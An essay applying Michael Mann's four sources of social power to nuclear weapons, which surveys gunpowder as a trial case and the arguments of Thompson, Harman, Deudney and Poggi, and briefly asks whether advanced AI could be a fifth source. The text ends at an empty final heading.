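# Nuclear Weapons, Advanced AI and the Sources of Social Power

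## Mann's four sources of power and what qualifies as one

Michael Mann is a historical sociologist who studies how states, classes, armies and other large structures formed and changed over centuries. His main work, *The Sources of Social Power*, was published in four volumes between 1986 and 2013 and covers prehistory to 2011. Its central claim is that people organise power in four basic ways (ideological, economic, military and political) and that none of them alone determines how a society turns out. Mann calls this the IEMP model, after the initials.

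Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels held that economic relations ultimately shape society. The German sociologist Max Weber doubted that anyone could say much in general about which kind of power matters most. Mann explained in the *Introduction* (2013) to his second volume, first published in 1993, that he rejected Marx's answer and hoped to improve on Weber's. He argued that the balance among the sources of power shifts from one period to the next. In the eighteenth-century West, for instance, economic and military power mattered most.

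In *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann defines power as the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. People cooperate and fight to reach their various goals, and societies grow out of these dealings. Mann sees a society as several overlapping networks, each with its own reach, rather than a single bounded unit. A peasant in medieval France, for example, belonged to a church that covered most of Europe, an economy that hardly extended past the nearest market town, and a kingdom whose officers he might never meet.

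### The four sources

Ideological power comes from the human need to find meaning in life and to share norms and rituals. The usual example is the medieval Catholic Church. G. William Domhoff, an American sociologist who uses Mann's model to study who holds power in the United States, ranks it as the most powerful organisation in Europe during the thousand years when the continent was called Christendom (*An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, 2012). Europe then had many small, weak states, and the Church supplied rules of conduct that held across all of them. Mann also counts secular creeds as ideological power, including socialism, nationalism and racism.

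Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature. Its main modern form is industrial capitalism. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, used General Motors to show how economic power differs from government. The company ruled the assembly of cars and, to some extent, the prospects of its workers, shareholders and customers, but it did not rule the territory around Detroit. It grew wherever it could find buyers, with no natural territorial limit.

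Military power is the social organisation of concentrated, lethal violence. In *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, Domhoff gives an example from Chinese history of a group that had military power before it governed. Armed outsiders conquered the existing state or states, kept the means of violence for themselves, and in time were assimilated as the new rulers. Supplies limit this kind of power. Until quite recently, an army could carry only enough food to march 50 or 60 miles, and beyond that it had to take food from the land it passed through.

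Political power is the centralised regulation of a territory, which means the power of states. A state can have this power while doing little. By Mann's estimate, a European king around 1505 paid for his household and a few counsellors, acted as the highest court, regulated trade across his borders, issued coins, and occasionally fought a war with the help of loyal barons. This almost certainly took less than one percent of national wealth, but nobody else could make rules for the whole kingdom.

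### Why armies and states are separate entries

Mann treats military and political power as separate sources, whereas Weber would have grouped them together. Weber defined a state as having specialised institutions and staff, a centre, a bounded territory, and a monopoly of binding rule-making that rests on a monopoly of physical violence. Mann kept all of this except the monopoly of violence because, he argued, armies and governments organise people differently. Guerrillas, feudal levies and warrior bands have fought well without a single centre or a fixed territory.

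Military and political power also differ in reach. An army can control daily life only where it has troops and good supply lines nearby. It can threaten people much further away, which is often enough to get tribute or outward obedience. A government's rules, by contrast, apply evenly across its territory. Mann's modern example was Britain's expedition to the Falkland Islands in 1982. Britain could defeat the Argentine regime, and could have done so again, but its victory gave the islands no political future.

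Domhoff adds evidence from the history of states. The earliest states had little or no military capability, most later ones never controlled every armed force in their territory, and generals have often overthrown the politicians who were supposed to command them. Most theorists still treat military force as part of the state. In his *Introduction* to a 2006 collection of essays on Mann, Schroeder describes Mann's separation of military power from political power as the most distinctive part of the model and a contentious one.

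### Power with others and power over others

Mann also distinguishes between collective and distributive power, a distinction he took from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons and applies across all four sources. Collective power is what people gain together over nature or outsiders, while distributive power is what some people hold over others. Most relationships involve both. Workers and employers, for example, fight over wages but have to cooperate to produce the income that wages come from.

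Collective and distributive power can grow at very different rates. Domhoff argues that collective power came first. In hunting and gathering bands, men hunted together and shared the meat, and when a leader tried to dominate the others, they stopped him with gossip, shunning or, as a last resort, murder. Mann uses the twentieth century as his example of large-scale collective power. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010, and the average person grew taller, lived twice as long and was twice as likely to be able to read. He adds that the same power over nature now threatens the environment.

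Mann's distinction between collective and distributive power affects what counts as a source of power. He leaves out science, which some critics would add, because scientists have raised collective power enormously while holding very little distributive power themselves. On that reasoning, a source of power must put some people in a position to direct others, not only increase what humanity can do.

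Mann uses two further pairs of terms to describe how power works. Authoritative power works through commands that people knowingly obey, and armies and states rely on it most. Diffused power spreads without anyone giving an order, as when a change in the price of wheat alters what thousands of farmers plant. Extensive power organises large numbers of people over great distances, while intensive power draws strong commitment from those who take part.

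### Tools for analysis

Mann (2012), in *Globalizations*, the opening chapter of the fourth volume, says that the sources are "ideal types" (Weber's term for deliberately simplified concepts that scholars compare with reality) and that none of them exists in pure form. Real institutions mix them, so Mann does not assign churches to one source and banks to another. Schroeder had earlier read the categories as something firmer than ideal types, so even sympathetic readers have not agreed on their exact status.

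A feudal manor could combine several sources of power. It was an economic estate, but where the king was weak the lord also held court and raised soldiers, and Mann describes such manors as "mini-states". A manor therefore doesn't belong to a single source, and it is more useful to ask which kinds of power the lord combined and what changed when he lost one of them to the king. The same applies to a weapon or a machine, which may strengthen several sources at once.

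One kind of power can also turn into another, which is why Domhoff compares power to energy in physics. The rich buy political influence, religious movements raise armies, and armies seize governments. The sources are still independent, because an army that takes over a government has to learn to govern, and that requires a different organisation.

### Four tests for a source

Mann never wrote a single list of criteria for what counts as a source of power. The four tests below combine points he made in different places, and he might have worded or weighed them differently.

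- Distinct organisational means: people can reach their goals through it by a form of organisation that the other sources do not offer.
- Its own networks: it connects people along lines that do not simply follow the lines of the other sources.
- Its own logic of development: it changes at its own pace and for its own reasons, even when the others push it off course.
- Irreducibility: nobody can fully explain it as a product or an instrument of the others.

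The test of organisational means goes back to the first volume, where Mann wrote that the four sources owe their importance to "the particular organizational means each possesses to attain human goals". He rejected the idea that they matter because people crave meaning, wealth, violence or order more than other things. People have founded organisations for most of their many purposes, but very few of those organisations have shaped whole societies.

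The other three tests come from *Response to the critics* (Mann 2016), which restated the model after he had finished the last volume. Each source, he wrote, generates its own networks of interaction and has its own logic of development, and none can be reduced to another. In his histories, for example, the Church's network crossed the borders of every kingdom in Europe. Economic change is usually slow and cumulative, while war can remake a society in a few years, and ideologies settle into routine for long periods until a crisis unsettles them. Prussia illustrates irreducibility. Weber was struck by how its state used a declining class of landowners to hold on to autocratic power while the rising classes were too timid to take it. These groups all needed the state and none could capture it, which is hard to explain if the state was merely the tool of a class.

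Political power poses a problem for the test of organisational means. In 1984 Mann wrote that the state has no means of power of its own, since it uses military, economic and ideological techniques that other groups also use. Only the state has a centre whose authority covers a whole territory and stops at its edge. His 1984 and 1986 statements are consistent only if "means" refers to a way of organising people, not a tool or technique.

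Mann concluded that virtually no technique in history belongs necessarily to the state or to the groups outside it, and writing illustrates this. In Mesopotamia the first scribes kept accounts in the storehouses of city-state temples, recording who owned what and who owed what to the community. For many centuries writing stayed largely inside the bureaucracy and helped sustain the Akkadian and later empires. Then, around 1000 BC, alphabetic script and parchment became common. Traders, village priests and loose federations such as the Phoenicians and the Greeks made the most use of them, so writing now strengthened the empires' rivals. Because monopolies on inventions tend not to last, they are a poor guide to whether an invention is a source of power.

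The tests leave a lot to judgement. Mann speaks of a "relative" degree of autonomy and does not say how much is enough. The network test is also easy to pass, since even chess players have networks. So the four tests are useful only when applied together, and only to things that operate on the scale of whole societies.

### Gunpowder as a trial case

The changes in European armies and states that historians call the "military revolution" began before guns, though gunpowder has changed armies more than most other tools. Between 1302 and 1315, infantry with spears, fighting in close formation, beat mounted nobles in a series of battles. Nobles who had relied on their own armed strength turned to the state, because only the state could raise a standing force of foot soldiers to protect their lands. Large artillery, which could destroy castles, came next. To survive the competition that followed,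 states needed large armies, which they could afford only by winning the loyalty of lords and merchants. Mann judges that by 1800 this revolution and the rise of capitalism had together transformed the West.

Gunpowder helped to change who could hold military power, what it cost, and which states survived, but it fails all four tests. Nobody organised people through gunpowder itself. Gunners served in regiments, founders worked for arsenals or private firms, and the money came from taxes and loans. No network of gunpowder users cut across the armies of Europe as the Church cut across its kingdoms. Guns improved, but largely at the pace that warring states and their suppliers set. A historian can use armies, taxes and trade to explain why castles fell and kings grew stronger, and treat the cannon as one ingredient. The battles of 1302 to 1315 support this reading, because a new way of drilling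 men with spears had already begun to shift power towards the state.

Tests about organisation exclude every tool, because a tool such as a cannon does not organise people. The harder question is whether a technology leads to a new form of organisation, rather than an army, state, business or church under another name. Gunpowder did not, though it made existing organisations larger and more expensive and ruined those that could not keep up.

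### From the bomb to advanced AI

Nuclear weapons challenge Mann's list much more than gunpowder did. He counts mutually assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked, among three great crises that still threaten the world, alongside the recession of 2008 and climate change. Yet his chapter on the world since 1945 opens with the same four sources as the first volume. He also uses nuclear power as his example of a scientific invention that came under the control of people who already held economic, political and military power.

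Advanced AI means the most capable general AI systems of 2025 and 2026 and their expected successors. These computer programs are trained on very large amounts of data and can write, reason, produce software and carry out long tasks in many fields. Nuclear weapons did not add a fifth source of power to Mann's list of four. Should advanced AI be counted as a fifth?

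## The case for counting nuclear weapons as military and political power

Mann wrote about nuclear weapons from the 1980s to the 2020s, but he does not appear to have asked in print whether they are a source of power in their own right. He treated them as part of military power and described their effects on states. The closest he came to giving a reason was his remark that people already in power took control of the invention. Any fuller argument has to be reconstructed by applying the four tests to his comments on the bomb, and he might not accept every step.

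### What Mann wrote about the bomb

Nuclear weapons did once lead Mann to add a source of power to his list. In *An interview with Michael Mann* (2022), he told Maya Adereth that his part in the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the British movement against the bomb, "persuaded me to add a fourth form of power" to Weber's three. But he added military power in general, which includes Roman legions as well as missile crews. He gave this account decades after the event, so it is better evidence of how he sees his model than of how he arrived at it. Still, he is unlikely to have left nuclear weapons off the list through oversight.

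Mann's 1987 essay *The Roots and Contradictions of Modern Militarism*, reprinted in his 1988 book *States, War and Capitalism*, defined militarism as attitudes and practices that treat war and preparation for war as normal and desirable. He found three kinds in the late Cold War. The elites of East and West shared a "deterrence-science militarism", the Soviet people had a militarised form of socialism, and Western citizens followed wars much as they followed sport. He traced all three to a longer history of war, which he divided into limited, citizen and nuclear phases.

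Limited war was the European norm between about 1648 and 1914. Rulers fought short campaigns that they could plan with some hope of gain. In the Seven Years War (1756–1763), for example, Britain paid Prussia to tie down French troops in Europe while it took French colonies in North America, the West Indies and India. Mann calls this almost an accountants' war. Citizen war, which reached its height in the two world wars, mobilised whole populations. In the nuclear phase, specialists prepare for a war from which no one could expect to gain.

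Even so, Mann stressed how little the planners' habits changed. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had taught that a state wins by concentrating its resources against the enemy's army. The Second World War weakened that principle, because both sides also attacked shipping routes and civilians. In Mann's account, nuclear strategy added further "shifts of emphasis" to a science of war that ran unbroken from the early nineteenth century to the Pentagon's war-gamers. He thought deterrence theory had even strengthened that science. If he was right, the bomb went to an existing institution with its own staff colleges and traditions. This is the best support in Mann's writing for classing the bomb as military power.

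By the fourth volume he put more weight on the break with the past. Mann (2013), in *Global crisis*, wrote that globalisation since 1945 had mostly spread familiar social structures over a larger area. The increase from 30 nation-states to 190, for example, had not greatly changed geopolitics. The one major exception was that peace had come quite suddenly to most of the world, chiefly because the nuclear threat made war between the greatest powers "completely and utterly irrational". He argued that military power had reached the limits of the earth and had come back at its makers like a "lethal boomerang". He therefore thought the bomb had changed the world in a way that the global spread of capitalism had not, and he still described the change as one in military power relations.

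The volume's layout fits this. Mann gave the 2008 recession and climate change a chapter each but gave none to the nuclear crisis. He summarizes the bomb's effects on the world at the start of the climate chapter, perhaps because he believed that people had already taken evasive action against nuclear war but not yet against warming.

Mann's *On Wars* (2023), a history of warfare from ancient Rome to recent conflicts in the Middle East, kept his model of four sources of power unchanged. Christian Olsson's review of the book, *Between Structural Determinants and Contingency* (2024), describes all four sources at work in Mann's various paths to war. Mann's essay *Explaining the Irrationality of War* (2024), which draws on the same research, again counts armed force as one of only four ways in which people can get what they want. He finds that in most societies only a few people decide on war,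 and his most extreme example is the authority of recent American presidents to launch nuclear missiles that could destroy the world. Other critics of the bomb, including the English historian E. P. Thompson in *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, thought it needed a category of its own.

### The four tests applied to an arsenal

Nuclear weapons have no distinct organisational means. An arsenal works through lethal force or the threat of it, which is already the means of military power. Its organisation is also military. Strategic Air Command, which the United States set up in 1946 to deliver atomic bombs, had ranks, orders and drill like any other command.

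Nuclear weapons reduced the number of people a state needs for its defence. A mass army needs millions of conscripts, and a government has to keep them willing to fight, which is one reason Mann connects the world wars with the extension of citizens' rights. A missile force needs thousands of specialists, so rulers who rely on it depend less on the rest of the population. This changes how force is organised, but earlier changes in warfare did something similar. The foot soldiers who beat mounted nobles in the fourteenth century also changed whom a king depended on, and nobody counts infantry as a separate source of social power.

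Nuclear weapons are produced by a network that extends well beyond the armed forces into laboratories, universities and private firms. An article in The New York Review of Books on the American defence budget for 1981 described how the Defense Department was using its money to buy and keep scientists and engineers, who were designing the weapons of ten and twenty years ahead. The budget included $16.5 billion for research, development and testing. The largest single item was $1.5 billion for the MX, a new land-based nuclear missile.

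This network included both soldiers and civilians, but it did not extend across states as the medieval Church did, with its own income, law and courts in every kingdom. American weapons scientists had government contracts and security clearances, and their Soviet counterparts worked for the other side. The best candidate for a separate nuclear network is the group Mann identified in 1987, the strategists of East and West who had come to think about war in much the same way. But they shared only a doctrine, not an organisation, much as European officers of the nineteenth century had read the same books on strategy before fighting each other.

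**Its own logic of development.** The bomb comes closest to passing this test. Each superpower kept building weapons because the other did, long after each could destroy the other. Another writer in The New York Review of Books, discussing American strategy under Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defence, argued that successive planners had made ever more elaborate preparations for a war they in some sense knew to be unwinnable. The Soviet Union did much the same. No obvious political purpose explains such preparations, so the weapons can seem to have developed according to a logic of their own.

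Arms races are older than nuclear weapons. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other before 1914 for the same reason: a state arms because it is afraid, and its neighbour becomes afraid and arms in turn. The number of nuclear warheads also eventually followed politics. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today, and most of that fall came after the Soviet Union and the United States stopped being enemies. If the arms race had been independent of politics, the end of the Cold War should have made less difference.

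If a candidate does fairly well on this test alone, that does not prove much, because Mann has changed his mind about the test. In *The sources of social power revisited* (2006), he said that the sources have some causal autonomy but are too closely entwined to have "logics of development". In 2016 and again in 2022, he said that each source does have its own logic of development.

**Irreducibility.** The four existing sources of power (military, political, economic and ideological) can explain why the bomb appeared when it did. The American government feared that Germany would build one first. It paid for the work with public money, hired industrial firms such as DuPont to build and run the plants, and relied partly on physicists whom fascism had driven out of Europe.

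Something with so many causes need not be a further source of social power. Mann's word "entwining" describes this situation. In *Interrogations #2 with EOW comments* (2002), the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright explained to his students that the sources interact and their effects do not simply add up, so the result cannot be reduced to any one of them. On this reading, an outcome can be irreducible to economic or military power without being another source.

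The harder objection is that none of Mann's four sources includes the physical fact that one weapon can destroy a city, which a historian needs to explain what happened after the bomb was built. Nobody in 1940 could have deduced from the history of armies that the strongest states would stop fighting each other directly. A defender of Mann can answer that many physical facts have had large social effects without being ways of organising people. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people and changed relations between lords and peasants. Armies and states have organised the use of the bomb so far.

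An arsenal therefore fails the four tests less decisively than gunpowder did. It clearly fails the test of means. It also fails the test of networks, though the strategists are a partial exception. Whether it fails the other two is debatable.

### A weapon too destructive to use

In the conclusion to his fourth volume, Mann (2013) wrote that the easing of the Cold War "plus the advent of nuclear weapons" brought "a decline in usable military power". Usable military power is force that a state can employ without destroying what it wants to gain or protect, so a state can lose it even while its arsenal grows.

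Mann called Prussia's 1866 war against Austria relatively rational for Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, because Bismarck expected it to be short, with few deaths. He also had a fair chance of winning, and victory would bring territory and leadership in Germany and help to unite the country behind Prussia. None of this holds under mutually assured destruction, because the loser could still ruin the winner and a nuclear strike could wreck the territory in dispute. The extra destruction a state can cause with each additional warhead therefore does little to help it achieve its aims.

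This fits badly with the idea of a new source of power. Mann's sources matter because people can use them to reach goals, so a fifth source should add to what its holders can do. The bomb instead deprived the strongest states of war, which they had used to settle many earlier disputes. Existing kinds of power largely filled the gap, as diplomacy and trade took over some of what armies had done. Mann's example is the European Union, which he calls an economic giant and a "military dwarf" and considers unprecedented.

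But a weapon can give its owner power without being detonated. One writer on Weinberger's strategy described deterrence as the threat that an attacker will suffer something unacceptably horrible. If the threat works, it stops people from doing what they would otherwise have done, which is power by Mann's own definition. The bomb's disuse shows only that its power is narrow. An arsenal is very effective at deterring threats to its owner's survival. Political scientists disagree about how well nuclear threats work as coercion for other purposes, such as making a neighbour give up a province.

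Mann's claim is also somewhat too broad. He names two causes, and the bomb is only one of them. Nuclear weapons also do not explain every failure of American force. In the 2022 interview he said that the United States had not won a war of any significance since 1945, but his reasons were that Americans would not accept large numbers of their own dead and that Washington could no longer find local clients able to govern for it. Those limits would apply in Iraq or Afghanistan even if nuclear weapons did not exist.

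War did not disappear, either. Mann argues that the superpowers deflected their conflict onto poorer countries, which he considers rational for Washington and Moscow, if not for the governments and movements they used to fight it. Siniša Malešević (2016), in *Nationalism and military power in the twentieth century and beyond*, calls Mann's picture of weakening military power optimistic and expects coercion and war to grow as the main organisations in society grow stronger. Mann later moved some way toward this view. Olsson reports that Mann's *On Wars* finds no clear long-term trend in how often or how intensely people fight, and no reason to expect a more peaceful future, although wars of conquest had almost vanished before Russia invaded Ukraine.

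The remaining claim is that nuclear-armed great powers cannot sensibly fight an all-out war with each other. This is narrower than a claim that military power has declined worldwide, but it is enough for the argument about the sources of social power, because these states have the largest arsenals and would have gained the most if the bomb had created a new way of ruling others.

### Japan and West Germany

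Extended deterrence is a nuclear state's promise to protect allies with its arsenal. The United States made this promise to West Germany, which joined NATO in 1955, and to Japan, with which it signed a security treaty in 1951 and a revised one in 1960. Both countries renounced nuclear weapons of their own. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, promised in 1954 not to manufacture them on West German territory. In 1967 the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Satō, told parliament that Japan would not possess them, produce them or allow them in.

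The governments in Bonn and Tokyo had political power in the full sense. They made laws, collected taxes and ran courts and schools across their territories, but they could not order the nuclear strike on which their defence ultimately depended. An American president could order it, but he could not tax a farmer in Bavaria or change the school curriculum in Osaka. Control was also divided at individual air bases, where West German crews trained to deliver some of the American warheads stationed in their country while American personnel kept custody of the warheads.

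The Finnish sociologist Risto Heiskala (2015) uses the same period to defend Mann's list. He argues that Mann's histories justify separating military from political power, because military and political control have often been separate, as in the Roman Empire and in Western Europe and Japan after 1945. Weber's definition of the state fits these cases less well. If a state holds the monopoly of legitimate violence on its territory, it should not need another state's weapons there to survive. West Germany did need them, but it was clearly a state.

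The separation of military from political power was incomplete. West Germany had an army of nearly half a million in the 1980s, and Japan had its Self-Defense Forces, so only the highest level of military power was held abroad. That power also belonged to a state, the United States, whose government controlled both the tax system and the missiles. Washington gained political influence from the arrangement as well. It pressed West Germany to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, which it did in 1969. But Washington was far from governing either country, because it had a strong say in foreign policy and hardly any in how Germans or Japanese ran their domestic affairs.

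Placing weapons on an ally's soil does not change who holds the power. The book chapter *The Missiles of 1962* gives the example of Vladimir Putin's announcement in March 2023 that Russia would station tactical nuclear warheads in Belarus. As long as Moscow decides on their use, Belarus becomes a target but gains very little military power.

### Whether military power belongs inside political power

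The Italian sociologist Gianfranco Poggi thought Mann should not have counted military power as a separate source. Poggi's *Forms of Power* (2001) used three sources, political, economic and ideological, and he defended this "Holy Trinity" in a chapter for the 2006 collection of essays on Mann. He argued that political power ultimately rests on the ability to coerce, so whoever commands organised violence already has the basis of political power, and an army is one of political power's specialised instruments. Schroeder, who edited both collections on Mann, also counted three sources in 2016.

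Mann replied in 2006 by keeping all four sources of power. He argued that they are real networks of people whose boundaries rarely coincide. If an army can reach different people from those a government can regulate, treating military and political power as one source hides a difference that historians need to see.

He distinguished political from military power more sharply in a later interview with the historian Miguel Bandeira Jerónimo. Political power, he said, uses coercion that is mostly non-lethal, routine and governed by rules. Military power uses lethal violence to terrify, wound and kill, with few rules or none. Relations between states lie in between, and belong to politics in peace and to military power in war. The geographer Derek Gregory quoted this in *The rule of war*, on his site Geographical Imaginations, and was puzzled by it. He objected that modern armies are highly bureaucratic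 and surrounded by law, and that even irregular fighters follow codes of some kind.

Gregory was not writing about nuclear weapons, but his objection is especially strong for them. They are probably the most rule-bound weapons ever made. Officers need authenticated orders to launch them, no one may handle a warhead alone, and for decades treaties limited the size of the two largest arsenals. By Mann's definition, a missile would be largely political in its silo and become military at launch, which is odd because its whole effect comes from the time it spends in the silo.

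The awkwardness is a reason to count the bomb as both military and political power. The bomb is a military threat because people fear mass killing, but heads of government decide whether to use it and diplomats negotiate over how many there are, so control of it is political. Poggi could fairly say that no other weapon ties violence so closely to the state.

Even nuclear states show why Mann distinguished military from political power. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998. In October 1999 its army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, overthrew the elected prime minister. The army was a separate network with its own leaders and loyalties, and having the bomb did not bring it under civilian control. Schroeder had expected in 2006, before Mann published the later volumes, that the Cold War's deterrence militarism would help to vindicate the separate category. The cases of Pakistan,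 Japan and West Germany do support it, but they are evidence about how often the two kinds of power are separate. Poggi could accept all of them and still describe armies as a branch of politics.

Malešević raises a different objection, that Mann's strict separation of military from political power leads into "explanatory blind alleys". He prefers to study long-term processes, above all the growth of bureaucracies that organise coercion. Nuclear weapons suit that approach rather well, because ministries, laboratories and missile commands all belong to one growing apparatus. None of these critics suggests that nuclear weapons should count as a separate source of power. Poggi's shorter list would move them from military to political power.

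### Giddens and Tilly

Like Mann, the British sociologist Anthony Giddens used a list of four, but with different entries. *The Nation-State and Violence* (1985) describes modern societies through capitalism, industrialism, surveillance and control of the means of violence. *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) links each of these to one great danger, including ecological disaster for industrialism, totalitarian rule for surveillance and nuclear war for military power.

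Giddens therefore classed the bomb much as Mann did, but unlike Mann he gave industrial technology its own entry in his list. He wrote of the "industrialisation of war", meaning that modern armies depend on factories and applied science, and a nuclear arsenal is a clear example. Giddens partly meets the objection that Mann's scheme gives too little weight to machines, without treating any single weapon as a source of power.

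Charles Tilly, an American historical sociologist, explained how European states formed with only two main terms, coercion and capital. *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) defines coercion to include threatened as well as actual harm, so a deterrent that is never fired counts as coercion without any adjustment. Tilly's definition is simpler than Mann's in this respect, but it covers both soldiers and police, so it cannot by itself distinguish the government that ruled West Germany from the government whose missiles protected it.

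## The case that nuclear weapons needed a category of their own

Some writers thought the bomb had changed society too deeply to count as one more weapon. E. P. Thompson argued that the business of making nuclear weapons had become a force driving whole societies towards destruction. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that nuclear explosives ended the state's ability to protect its people. Garry Wills and Elaine Scarry wrote that the bomb had given one person the power to make war. None of them was answering Mann, but his tests can show whether they found a new source of power or a large change in the old ones.

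### Exterminism

Thompson published *Notes on Exterminism* in *New Left Review* in 1980, a few months after NATO decided to station American cruise missiles in Western Europe. He complained that many of his fellow Marxists blamed the arms race on Western imperialism and treated the bomb as a mere thing, which could not be a cause in history.

Marx linked the hand-mill to feudal lords and the steam-mill to industrial capitalists. Thompson asked what kind of society comes from factories that make the means of extermination. His answer was "exterminism", his term for the features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it towards killing multitudes. He did not think anyone intended this result.

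The argument starts with the people who design, build, guard and justify nuclear weapons. In both superpowers they had their own hierarchies, rules of secrecy and first claim on money and skilled staff, and they kept planning new weapons whether or not relations with the other side were improving. Thompson borrowed the phrase "technology creep" from the American writer Deborah Shapley for this slow pressure for new weapons, which came from scientists promoting their work, managers wanting to test improvements and armed services wanting the latest model.

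The weapons also narrowed later governments' choices. Thompson compared European settlers in North America, who had muskets, with the peoples they met, who had bows. He wrote that if the settlers had also had only bows, they would have had to negotiate.

His best evidence was that the arsenals grew whether relations between the superpowers were good or bad. The superpowers had 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979, and he expected about 24,000 by 1985 even if both kept to SALT II, the arms treaty they had signed in 1979. Soviet forces seemed to grow faster during the 1970s, when relations were fairly calm. The first SALT agreement, of 1972, limited the number of missiles, but American planners accepted it knowing that they could put several warheads on each one. By 1975, Soviet designers had also put several warheads on single missiles.

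Thompson also cited Chevaline, a £1,000 million upgrade to the warheads on Britain's Polaris submarine missiles. Conservative prime minister Edward Heath authorised it in 1973. Labour prime ministers Harold Wilson and James Callaghan continued it in secret, and the next Conservative government announced it to a startled parliament in 1980. According to Thompson, one motive was to find work for the scientists at Aldermaston, Britain's weapons laboratory. Chevaline is good evidence that a weapons programme can outlast the politicians who start it. But it also had a military purpose, to get past the missile defences around Moscow, and a prime minister could have cancelled it at each stage.

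In the second part of *Notes on Exterminism*, Thompson compared exterminism to militarism and imperialism. Imperialism rested on navies, trading companies and arms makers. It began as a fairly rational pursuit of markets and raw materials, but in time it gained a momentum that ruined some of the empires it had built. Thompson thought exterminism rested on the weapons system in the same way and had reached the same stage. One difference was that conquered peoples eventually resist an empire, whereas the superpowers were equals and each grew stronger by confronting the other.

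### A Marxist reply

Chris Harman (1980), a British Marxist, answered Thompson within months in *Marxism and the Missiles*. He agreed that the rulers on both sides were prisoners of their own competition, but he saw nothing new in that, because Marx had already described capitalists the same way. A factory owner who stops exploiting workers and reinvesting the proceeds goes out of business, so he carries on even though the whole system is heading for crisis.

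Lenin and his fellow Bolshevik Nikolai Bukharin had applied the idea to the First World War. They argued that firms in each country had merged into a few giants with close ties to the state, and that these giants had expanded beyond their home countries. States then armed themselves to protect markets, factories and raw materials abroad. For Harman, the competition that had once produced battleships and poison gas now produced nuclear missiles. He included the Soviet Union in this account, arguing that Stalin's government had squeezed workers and peasants to build the heavy industry it needed to match Western arms, and had then sought more resources abroad.

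The disagreement had practical consequences. Thompson called exterminism a human issue rather than a class issue, and wanted churches, scholars, trade unionists and East European dissidents to resist it together. Harman found it strange to give Britain's 12 million trade unionists no more prominence than its 45,000 university teachers.

Harman had a better account of why the Cold War grew tense again around 1980. He argued that the great powers got on fairly well while the world economy was booming, and that economic crisis revived their quarrels. But this doesn't explain why the arsenals kept growing in the calm years, which was Thompson's main point. Harman's treatment of the Soviet Union is weaker still. He had to describe a country without private capital as one great firm, "USSR Ltd", on the grounds that it built up arms to match its rivals. Ancient empires did that too, so his explanation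 relies more on rivalry between armed states than on capitalism.

The Welsh critic Raymond Williams, another Marxist, objected to the idea that the bomb had come about without anyone choosing it. In *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*, he asked who had "given us" the hand-mill, the steam-mill and the missile factories. Governments that were already firebombing cities sought the atomic bomb deliberately, for purposes they understood. Thompson could accept this, since he held that the arms race had begun for reasons that later no longer controlled it.

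Thompson expected the superpowers to collide within two decades. He asked whether their course was becoming irreversible and hoped someone would refute him. In 1987, however, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, including the cruise missiles he had protested against. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) attributes much of this to ideas. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had revised Soviet Marxism to put the survival of the human species before the struggle between classes, and Ronald Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Historians still argue about why the Cold War ended, but a few leaders clearly changed the direction of the arms race. This counts against the idea that the arms race had a momentum no ruling group could control, and fits better with Thompson's hope that political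 pressure could work against it.

### States as eggs

Deudney presents his own argument as a summary of a school of thought he calls "nuclear one-worldism", though he has long been one of its main theorists. The school holds that nuclear explosives have changed what people can physically do to one another, and that survival therefore requires an equally large change in political order.

The first claim depends on how states used to protect people. An invader normally had to defeat or get past a country's army before destroying its cities, and distance, mountains and seas gave defenders more time. Scholars of international relations have often compared states to billiard balls, which can knock into each other without breaking. Deudney says that nuclear weapons turned the billiard balls into eggs. A single warhead can destroy a city, and a ballistic missile can reach almost any place from any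 other in less than an hour.

The idea dates from the early nuclear age. Van Munster and Sylvest (2013) describe how many scholars of international politics reconsidered military force in the decade after the first hydrogen bomb. One of them was John Herz, a German-born American political scientist. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he argued that the state had rested on a "hard shell" of defensible territory, which bombers and nuclear weapons had pierced.

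In the 1970s scientists found that gases and soot from many nuclear explosions could thin the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1980s they calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to chill the interiors of the continents for several years and ruin harvests. Researchers still dispute how much smoke would rise high enough to do this. If the calculations are roughly right, a country that launched a large attack would suffer disaster even if its enemy never fired back. Deudney calls this "self-assured destruction". The United States military had paid for much of the earth science behind these findings because it wanted to track fallout and fight in new environments.

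Many strategists reject the conclusion. Deudney sorts them into a "repair" school, which treats the bomb as another weapon that calls for better strategy, and a "reform" school, which relies on deterrence and arms control and leaves states as they are. He and the reformers disagree about whether deterrence counts as protection. A reformer can argue that a country nobody dares to attack is as safe as one with strong defenses. Deudney answers that this safety depends on every nuclear government avoiding a fatal mistake. He points to accidents with nuclear weapons, and to evidence that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than people had thought. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 can't settle the disagreement, because luck could also explain it.

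The second claim, about a new political order, has had less success. Early one-worlders mostly wanted a world state, but they could not show how to stop it from becoming a tyranny. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, thought a world state was necessary but, for the time being, impossible. Instead of a world state, Deudney proposes a union of states in which nobody, including the union itself, keeps nuclear weapons ready to fire. Campbell Craig, a scholar of international politics, argues that nuclear weapons are part of the reason great powers have been at peace, so dismantling the present order might make war more likely.

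States did not decline in the meantime. Herz reconsidered his view in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968), after a decade in which dozens of former colonies had become territorial states and the nuclear powers had not used their weapons.

### One person's order

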